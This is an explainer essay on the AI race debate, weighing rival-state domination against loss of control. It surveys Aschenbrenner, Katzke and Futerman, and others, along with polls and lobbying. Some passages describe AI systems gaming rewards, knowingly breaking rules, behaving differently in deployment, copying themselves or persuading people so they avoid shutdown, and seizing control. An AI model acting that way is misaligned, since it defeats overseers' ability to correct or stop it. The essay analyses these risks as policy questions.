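# Rival-state domination or loss of control: weighing the two catastrophes of an AI race

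## The two catastrophes and the choice between racing and restraint

An AI race is a contest between states, or between companies that states support, to be first to develop advanced artificial intelligence. The policy debate focuses on two possible catastrophes. A hostile state could win the race and use its AI to impose its will on everyone else, or hastily built AI could escape human control. The first risk is the main reason people give for going faster, and the second is the main reason they give for slowing down. A government that takes both seriously has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

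Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, divide the debate into two camps. One wants the United States and its democratic allies to build the most powerful AI first, in a project modelled on the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in 2024. That year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program". The other camp considers the technology itself extremely dangerous and wants international cooperation that includes China. Some in this camp want a single international project or a worldwide moratorium.

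Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI because they find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat by an adversary was worse than the risk of nuclear war. They call the gamble "global Russian roulette" because several powers could take it at once. If two states each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19%, and with three states it would be 27%. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states instead deter one another from bids for AI dominance.

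For contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who during the Manhattan Project would accept at most about a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would destroy the world. A 10% risk is more than thirty thousand times as large. Compton ranked the outcomes in the opposite order from the slogan, and Katzke and Futerman quote him as preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to any chance of ending mankind.

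### What the two catastrophes are

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) would handle most of them at least as well as the most competent people do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might stand as far above humans as humans stand above frogs or fieldmice, and notes that for now it remains a theoretical possibility. Strategists worry most about reaching it through a feedback loop: once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they speed up the development of better AI systems, which speed it up further. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), if this happens, a state that enters the loop slightly ahead will widen its lead, because its better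 systems also do better research, and its rivals will never catch up.

Such a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to overpower every rival. At present even a weaker nuclear power can deter a stronger one, because it could still destroy some of its attacker's cities in return. AI could remove this deterrent if it could locate all the weaker side's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stopped every missile. Whether any AI could do this is disputed. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that AI may improve in steps so small that being one step ahead would not let a state overpower its rival.

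In rival domination, a hostile state controls advanced AI and uses it to impose its will on others, perhaps permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a nation that alone possessed superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Such a conquest might last through lock-in, in which AI makes a political order or a set of values so stable that hardly anyone could reverse it. Regimes have always depended on human supporters, whose loyalty can waver. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters, and could then survive for an extremely long time.

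All of this assumes that the AI does what its owners want. Getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend is called alignment, and experts disagree about how hard it will be. An order can leave out most of what the person giving it wants, as when the sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour they like, and Rendall and colleagues explain that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. They cite systems that knowingly broke rules to do so, among them the AI agents in a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Developers can also reward what a system does without learning why it does it, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently in use. An AI can do harm without being hostile. Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose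 anthill lies where an engineer, who has nothing against ants, needs to flood the land for a hydroelectric scheme.

Loss of control is the outcome in which advanced AI acts against human wishes and no state or person can correct or stop it, with consequences up to human extinction. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), describes AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Switching the AI off would not work if, as Rendall and colleagues suppose, it had already copied itself across the internet or persuaded people to leave it running. Loss of control can also be passive, an idea that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes from the International AI Safety Report. In this case, people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it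 or because competitors are doing the same. For instance, military commanders might hand targeting to AI because they expect the enemy to do so and cannot risk being slower.

Alignment therefore largely decides which of the two catastrophes a finished superintelligence could cause. A hostile state that solves alignment can dominate others, while any state that fails to solve it loses control. Amadori and colleagues find that experts who predict dominance and those who predict extinction largely agree about the speed and scale of AI development, but disagree about whether a superintelligence's operators could control it. A third group expects AI to replace a great deal of human labour without giving any one state dominance or endangering humanity. On that view, neither catastrophe is a strong reason to race or to stop.

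### Degrees of each catastrophe

Both terms cover a range of outcomes. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) place published scenarios on scales of severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and arrive at three grades. "Deviation" causes some harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control broadly, as setting and reaching goals, and concludes that people have long been able to lose some of it to systems much weaker than superintelligence.

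Only the strict grade clearly fits the definition above, since people could still stop the others. The scale also has no grade for a world in which people survive with no say over their future, because Stix and colleagues set aside human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method. Amadori and colleagues do count that world among the outcomes the extinction doctrine predicts. The omission matters when weighing the two catastrophes, because a living but powerless humanity looks much more like a conquered country than an extinct species. Stix and colleagues also observe that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report implies that there is no clear way back. Because definitions differ in these ways, two forecasters who agree about what will happen could give very different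 probabilities for "loss of control".

In the mildest form of domination, a state keeps its government and its nuclear weapons but has to accept a stronger power's terms. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance" and distinguish it from a "strategic monopoly", which would let its holder reshape world affairs as it liked. The most extreme outcome they describe is an "unshakable totalitarian regime" that rests on AI surveillance. Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States, once it was clearly going to win, should offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of AI in exchange for a non-proliferation regime. An American reader may see this as a generous settlement, but to Beijing it would be a mild form of rival domination.

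The United States and China are the usual example because a project of this size needs AI laboratories, data centres and chip plants that few states have. Katzke and Futerman regard the United States and its allies as uniquely placed to attempt one, and China as a possible competitor. Most of the published argument is written from the American point of view, with China as the hostile state. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors have created and spread almost all of the claims that it is.

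### Four outcomes and two choices

Besides the two catastrophes, a government has to consider a good outcome and a great-power war. In a good outcome, people keep control of advanced AI or do without it, and no state subjugates the rest. Winning a race does not guarantee a good outcome. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people controlling a superintelligence would hold a decisive advantage over both their fellow citizens and foreigners, so a successful American project could end American democracy.

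War is a separate danger because it can start before anyone has built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear power's safety rests on its ability to retaliate. If a rival's superintelligence could take that ability away, building it threatens the state's existence, and the state has reason to act before the project is complete. The threatened state might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber operations or conventional weapons, hoping that a limited strike would not escalate. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

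Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But they think the danger would rise sharply if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

Racing means developing advanced AI as fast as possible to have it before a rival does. Restraint means slowing or stopping that development, alone or by agreement, and ranges from extra months of safety testing to a global moratorium. A state that wants a general technological lead is not necessarily racing in this sense. Katzke and Futerman judged in 2024 that such a lead, not superintelligence, was still the dominant aim in American politics.

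Each choice leaves all four outcomes open:

| Outcome | If a state races | If a state holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | It finishes first, keeps control of its AI and does not abuse its power | The rival holds back too, or builds AI that stays under control and does not use it to dominate |
| Rival domination | The rival finishes first, perhaps with stolen work | The rival carries on, finishes and keeps control |
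| Loss of control | Its own hurried AI escapes, or the rival's does | The rival's AI escapes |
| Great-power war | The rival attacks its project | It attacks the rival's project out of fear |

Rendall and colleagues note that at most one side can win a race, and it may not be the United States. A state that races can also have its work stolen, as when key information leaked from the original Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Restraint by one state removes only the risk from its own laboratories. If a rival failed to control its AI, that AI would threaten people in every country, including those whose governments had been careful. Even restraint on both sides might not last, since Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

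Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with a hypothetical case. The United States is about to build superintelligence and believes that doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control. It believes that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which will end in either loss of control or Chinese military supremacy. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. Katzke and Futerman do not endorse that conclusion; they think both countries would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. The case also favors racing because it begins when the United States is about to succeed, and so leaves out the chance of losing the race.

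Their 20% combines the two catastrophes, and separating them can change the decision. Suppose that China would also have a one-in-ten chance of losing control of whatever it built. Holding back would then carry a 2% risk of loss of control and an 18% risk of Chinese domination, while going ahead would carry a 10% risk of loss of control. Someone who shares Compton's ranking would compare the 10% with the 2% and hold back.

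## The case for racing: a rival's controlled AI is the greater danger

Many people who want the United States to race could accept Compton's ranking, even though it seems to lead straight to holding back. Some do not believe AI will ever escape human control, so the only danger they see is in who owns it. Others take loss of control seriously and think the United States can best prevent it by staying well ahead of China. Many more worry about lost markets and outdated weapons, and have little to say about superintelligence.

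### Aschenbrenner's argument

The most detailed case for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence well before China. The chapter ranges over military history, Chinese industry and arms control, but the argument comes down to five claims:

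1. A state that has superintelligence a year or more before its rivals gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. China could be that state.
3. A dictatorship with such an advantage could make its rule permanent.
4. No treaty would stop both countries from trying.
5. Only a large lead would give the United States enough time to make superintelligence safe.

Aschenbrenner illustrates the military claim with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and at that rate a lead of two or three years would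 equal the coalition's over Iraq. He thinks a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

The argument depends on how much AI speeds up military progress. If it only doubled the pace, a two-year lead would be worth four years of technology. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter the coalition. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence too, for example with mouse-sized drones that sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, or with robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Fearon's doubts about countermeasures apply to this claim.

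Aschenbrenner argued that China could catch up with the United States, though he did not think it was ahead or even trying very hard. He rated the best Chinese models of 2024 as level with the second tier of American laboratories, and he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI. China could already make chips that delivered perhaps a third to a half as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's equivalents. Over the previous decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected electricity to limit the largest AI projects more than chips would. Western laboratories had better algorithms, but he considered their security so poor that China could steal this work. It could also steal a finished model that does AI research, and then overtake the United States by using it with less caution.

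Aschenbrenner extends the lock-in argument to permanent tyranny. He imagines robotic police and soldiers that obey one leader perfectly, and AI systems that check each citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection, making coups and revolts impossible. He says he favours democracy because he does not know whether American values, or any others, are the right ones, and wants a world that can still notice and correct its mistakes.

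That reason counts against any permanent winner, including an American one. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone who held such power would find it hard not to use it, and he puts his hope in the American constitution. He also admits that he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends and that it might leave other countries alone, so he is arguing only that a Chinese victory could bring permanent tyranny.

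Aschenbrenner calls an international treaty on AI safety "fanciful". He thinks a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand how much it could gain by building superintelligence first. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads and neither could have won by cheating. With superintelligence, one secret crash programme might win outright, so neither side could safely trust the other. This is a good argument if a lead of a few months is decisive and cheating is easy to hide. If the advantage builds more slowly, the other side has time to discover the cheating and respond.

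The same reasoning creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's own plan, because it gives the trailing state the motive for attack that Katzke and Futerman describe. He calls the incentives for a first strike "tremendous". He would make his offer to China only once American victory is clear, partly to head off a last attempt at sabotage, but Beijing would be most tempted to attempt sabotage at that point. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States could count on reaching superintelligence without a preventive war.

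### Spending the lead on safety

On this view, racing also helps prevent loss of control, because a country with a lead can use some of it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner (2024) calls the control of AI much smarter than people an unsolved technical problem. He thinks researchers can solve it, but that failure "could easily be catastrophic". While AI is rapidly improving AI, the leading country might have to delay for six months or move much of its computing power from improving capabilities to safety work, which he calls "cashing in" part of the lead.

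A country two years ahead could take the six months and still lead by eighteen months, but a country only two months ahead would fall four months behind. Aschenbrenner expects that a government with the shorter lead would "almost certainly" carry on at full speed, despite the risks. He argues that a close race is the worst case for safety, and that the way to avoid it is to win by a wide margin.

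For this to work, the lead must be large and the leader must be willing to use it up. The military argument makes that willingness doubtful, because a president who believes a few months could decide the fate of the free world will not easily give up six. Rendall and colleagues also question whether Washington would care enough. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, and that its attempt to dismiss all probationary federal employees in early 2025 covered most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety.

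A country can also widen its lead without rushing to build AI, by guarding its secrets or keeping advanced chips from its rival. Aschenbrenner himself most urgently demands better security at the laboratories, since a rival who can steal everything could erase the lead with a single theft. Building faster helps only if the rival does not speed up in response.

### Which outcome race advocates fear more

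Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, gives the clearest ranking of the dangers. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he writes that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2023). He accuses China of treating AI as a tool for controlling its population and of planning to spread that system abroad. He names the channels as 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such as TikTok, in a passage reproduced in Buchman's notes on the essay.

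But Andreessen does not believe AI could cause human extinction, so he is not weighing that danger against Chinese dominance. He writes in the same essay that AI "doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you", because it is not alive, and that it is no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill anyone. His ranking therefore cannot help a reader who thinks AI might escape control. His reason for dismissing the danger is also weak. Rendall and colleagues call it a misconception that AI must be conscious to be a threat, since developers train systems to pursue complex strategies whether or not the systems experience anything.

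Aschenbrenner's fears are harder to rank. He writes that "the free world's very survival" is at stake, but also that, judging by history, the greatest existential risk is that AI will help people invent new means of mass killing. His example is North Korea using millions of stolen superintelligences to develop biological weapons. He argues that a close race makes Chinese domination, runaway AI and new weapons all more likely, so he thinks one remedy addresses all three. He never says whether he would prefer a permanent Chinese dictatorship to human extinction.

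Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in 2024. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, so Amodei hardly ignores the risks of AI. But he has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* set out an "entente strategy", in which allied countries would expand their AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. States that refused would face allied militaries strengthened by AI.

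People who accept the risk of losing control of AI can still favour racing if they think a rival would run a greater risk. If China will build superintelligence whatever happens, and with fewer precautions, American restraint would leave the whole world exposed to the more dangerous project. Even someone who agrees with Compton that extinction is far worse than subjugation could accept this argument. But it holds only if China would go ahead even if America held back, and if the American project would be safer. Aschenbrenner raises Chinese recklessness only as a possibility ("if they're willing to apply less caution") and offers little evidence that it is likely.

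Other advocates of racing have more familiar worries. In an interview reproduced on the blog Awesome Capital (2025), Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, says he worries less about Chinese AI on the battlefield than about the economic power it would bring. He suggests that by 2030 China could offer free AI doctors and tutors to the whole planet and spread its political philosophy along with them. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that victory goes to the country that best integrates new technology into fighting wars. Wang is not a straightforward advocate of racing, however, because he also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against gambling on loss of control.

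When he was the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks defined winning the race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Krishnan's confidence is hard to reconcile with the forecasts that Rendall and colleagues report, in which many people expect AGI within a decade. But it does explain why loss of control has so small a place in this view.

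Fear of ordinary decline is a reason to invest in AI, but it is a poor reason to accept a 10% chance of human extinction, because a country can win back a lost market or rebuild a neglected army. The officials who fear decline mostly avoid weighing it against extinction by assuming that superintelligence is far away. If they are wrong, they will have taken the risk without considering it.

The choice between these fears also affects chip policy. Selling advanced chips to China is reckless if the first country to build AGI gains lasting dominance, but it may be how America wins if the contest is over market share. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have every incentive to make its own.

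### The official American position

Washington has used the language of a race since at least 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Officials in the Biden administration had already begun to think this way. According to Transformer, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was followed by a spreading belief in Washington that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep a lasting advantage. The administration had restricted China's access to advanced chips before ChatGPT was released.

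Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that summer, opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan recommends removing regulatory barriers, speeding up construction of AI infrastructure, discouraging the states from regulating AI and buying more AI for the government, above all for the military. But the dominance it describes comes mainly from wide adoption of American technology, which is closer to Sacks's idea of victory than to Aschenbrenner's.

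The administration has also let Nvidia ship some of its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Allowing the shipments fits Sacks's aims well enough, but it makes little sense if the goal is to reach superintelligence two years before China.

Vice President JD Vance is perhaps the only senior official to have weighed the two catastrophes against each other in public. In the May 2025 interview transcribed as Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". Douthat had asked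 him to assume a danger of losing control, and Vance still hesitated because of what China might do.

Vance's answer is weaker than a case for racing, because he did not say that he would refuse to pause, or what he would do if China stopped too. In the same interview he said he had read a paper by the podcast's previous guest, who had predicted imminent disaster from AI. His own main worries were teenagers attached to chatbots and the collapse of cybersecurity. He has remained uneasy about AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts his recent remarks with the administration's push for deregulation. Those remarks are about people treating AI as a person and about certain uses of it, not about a race with China.

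Trump has shown no such hesitation. In September 2026, as calls for a slowdown grew, he declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. On August 10, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Zuckerberg speaks for no government, but his statement covers both ways of gaining a lead, speeding up and slowing rivals down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went furthest in merging the two dangers when he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Taken literally, that leaves out the possibility that an American system could escape American control. Even so, Transformer notes a report that Bessent was to lead AI talks that Washington and Beijing were considering.

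### The objection that the fear is good for business

Many of the people who warn about China stand to make money if the government believes them. The Transformer investigation, which draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026) by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, collects examples. The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill, which would have required safety tests on powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and linked it to every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules for training data.

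Aschenbrenner has a financial interest too. Soon after his manuscript appeared, Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for a fund built on its thesis. According to Transformer, the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, the things he urged America to build.

The argument works well in Washington, according to Andreessen. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that people there change their tone once China comes up: "we need American A.I. to succeed". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, made the same point more sourly, telling Transformer it was an open secret that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

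The claim that China can build enough power stations for superintelligence may be true even if a fund manager profits from making it. Transformer concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Companies' commercial interests also differ. Anthropic has pressed for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. The critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks that once gave $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic.

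Most of Aschenbrenner's case withstands this objection because outsiders can check its steps. Anyone can look up how much electricity China generates, and whether a large lead would allow more time for safety doesn't depend on who makes the claim. The objection is stronger against claims that the public has to take on trust. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI companies with earlier groups that had privileged information, had an interest in competitive policies, and exaggerated foreign threats. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

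## The case for restraint: AI that nobody controls is the greater danger

Race advocates assume that some government will control superintelligence. Supporters of restraint think it quite possible that nobody will, in which case it would hardly matter who built it first. An AI that escaped human control would threaten the country that built it as much as any other, and it could do irreversible damage.

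AI might help a dictatorship last indefinitely, so irreversibility alone does not make loss of control the worse danger. The more important difference is that a state can hope to escape rival domination by winning the race, but winning does not protect it from an AI it cannot control. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who reasoned that nations cannot exist without humanity, so a threat to humanity's existence is also a threat to national survival. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens would have to take that threat seriously. Katzke and Futerman accept this, but add that such a government might still run the risk if it thought conquest by a rival more likely.

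### A prohibition until superintelligence is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the most extreme version of this view. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with roughly today's methods and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI" would kill everyone. In their view, developers train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so they cannot choose the goals a system ends up with. They expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to defeat humanity, leaving no chance to try again. If they are right, the result would be the same whether a careful American laboratory or a careless Chinese one built it, and neither country would gain by winning the race.

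This conclusion depends on failure being close to certain. If a careful builder had even a one-in-three chance of keeping control, who was first and how carefully they worked would matter again. Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but they do not regard any loss-of-control scenario as inevitable.

Most supporters of restraint claim less than Yudkowsky and Soares. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the statement received more than 50,000 signatures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith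 Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Because Rice and Mullen signed, it is hard to dismiss the signatories as indifferent to national security.

The statement's signatories do not all agree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a "global ban". Which description fits depends on how hard the safety problem is. If scientists could solve it in two years, the prohibition would amount to a testing requirement. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about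 present methods, it would last until someone invented very different ones. The statement also does not specify which governments should act, or what they should do if one refuses.

### What Americans told the pollsters

Alongside the statement, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 64% of American adults opposed building superintelligence at least until it was shown to be safe. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

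The respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", such as planning a military campaign or designing better AI. They also read that several companies intended to build such systems, and that proponents expected "enormous benefits" while critics warned of "extreme risks". Their answers on when such AI should be developed ranged from never to as quickly as possible. The 64% combines the 30% who said never and the 34% who said only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

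Hardin's press release leaves out the "never" group and presents the whole 64% as people waiting for scientific agreement, although nearly half of them wanted something stricter. It also quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to count everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, including people with no clear view and the roughly 11% who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, a separate result that is easily confused with the first.

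The Bryson Gillette poll is good evidence that most Americans want caution, but much weaker evidence about which catastrophe they fear more. Respondents rated reasons for and against developing superhuman AI one at a time. 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop it, and 59% thought competing with other countries was a good reason to do so, so at least a quarter must have accepted both. The ratings do not show which reason people would put first if they had to choose, or how many of the 34% who want to wait for proof of safety would still want to if China did not wait.

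### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. For the sake of argument, they grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. They take no position on how likely an AI is to escape control. They argue only that this danger is greater if superintelligence is decisive than if it is not.

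An AI able to defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's, which raises the stakes of losing control. Katzke and Futerman think control would also be more likely to fail. To be decisive, a superintelligence would have to overpower both today's armed forces and whatever AI systems other countries had by then. They consider this plausible mainly if AI improves extremely fast around that point, for instance because AI systems have taken over AI research. Control methods that worked on one generation might then fail on the next, and researchers would have very little time to find new ones. A race would make this worse by drawing money and people away from work on control. So anyone who races because they expect superintelligence to be decisive should also expect it to be unusually hard to control.

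This argument applies to every builder, including China. It is a good reason to prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence to one in which several countries race to build it, but it is no reason for the United States to let China build one alone. A Chinese superintelligence that improved at the same speed would be just as hard to control.

### Does a decisive advantage require such speed?

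A country's military advantage depends on how many years ahead it is and how fast technology is advancing. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead matches the coalition's 20-year lead over Iraq only if AI makes military progress ten times faster. If AI made progress only four times faster, a five-year lead would produce the same gap, and researchers would have much longer to test each new system. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress or a long lead, and only very fast progress creates the trap that Katzke and Futerman describe.

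In a footnote, they give two reasons for thinking a long lead unlikely. Rivals would see the result coming and spy on the leader or attack it before its advantage was complete. Gradual gains would also spread across borders, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and a country can stay competitive without being at the frontier.

The point about gains spreading is the better of the two, although no country tried to keep electricity from its rivals as the United States restricts advanced chips. *Against racing to AGI* adds reasons why a long lead would be hard to hold. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its own system on the outputs of the leader's. AI companies also have poor security. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum placed them at level two or three on a common five-level scale, where level five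 would keep out the most capable state spies.

If rivals intervene as predicted, they replace one danger with the danger of war. Progress slow enough for the leader to keep control of its AI is also slow enough for a rival to see what is happening and start a war. The argument holds only if a rival would attack, which Rendall and colleagues doubt.

Katzke and Futerman have therefore shown that a decisive advantage makes dangerous speed more likely, but not that it requires such speed. Their paper is mostly careful about this distinction, but the short version for a wider audience, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), overstates the argument by claiming that such a pace would make reliable control methods "nearly impossible" to develop.

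If the speed comes from AI systems that do AI research, a government that never intended to race could face the same problem, unless it was willing to stop its own project. Aschenbrenner agrees that a leader should slow down at that stage, so he disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mainly about whether anyone in a race would have enough of a lead to do so.

### The costs and gains of racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept much of the race advocates' picture at first, and then argue that racing costs more and gains less than they suppose. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

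- a takeover by AI with the wrong goals;
- an owner who uses obedient AI to rule the world;
- a preventive war;
- a series of disruptions that weakens societies until they collapse;
- a gradual handover of power to AI systems because nobody can afford to be slower than their competitors.

Better alignment would directly address the danger of takeover but leave the other four dangers in place. Reducing those also takes laws, treaties and institutions, which democracies build slowly and partly in public. A race leaves less time for that work and encourages secrecy.

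Race advocates can reply that fast progress also helps safety, because researchers learn more from studying powerful systems than weak ones, and powerful systems can do some of the safety research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have only half as long to study and use each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. A government could make up for this by giving safety work twice as many people and computers, but in a race it would badly want them for building stronger AI. Much safety research also consists of tests that reveal when a system has become dangerous, and these are of little use to a government that will not stop in response to the results.

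Advocates of restraint doubt that the first state to reach AGI could dominate rivals only a step behind it. For example, a state at level 30 of AI development might overpower one at level 15, but not one at level 29. An intelligence explosion could open a large gap quickly, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that lost control of its AI would have no advantage over its rivals.

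Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express all this in a series of tables that give each outcome a value for one of two states. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters. The race advocates' view amounts to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
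| Race advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

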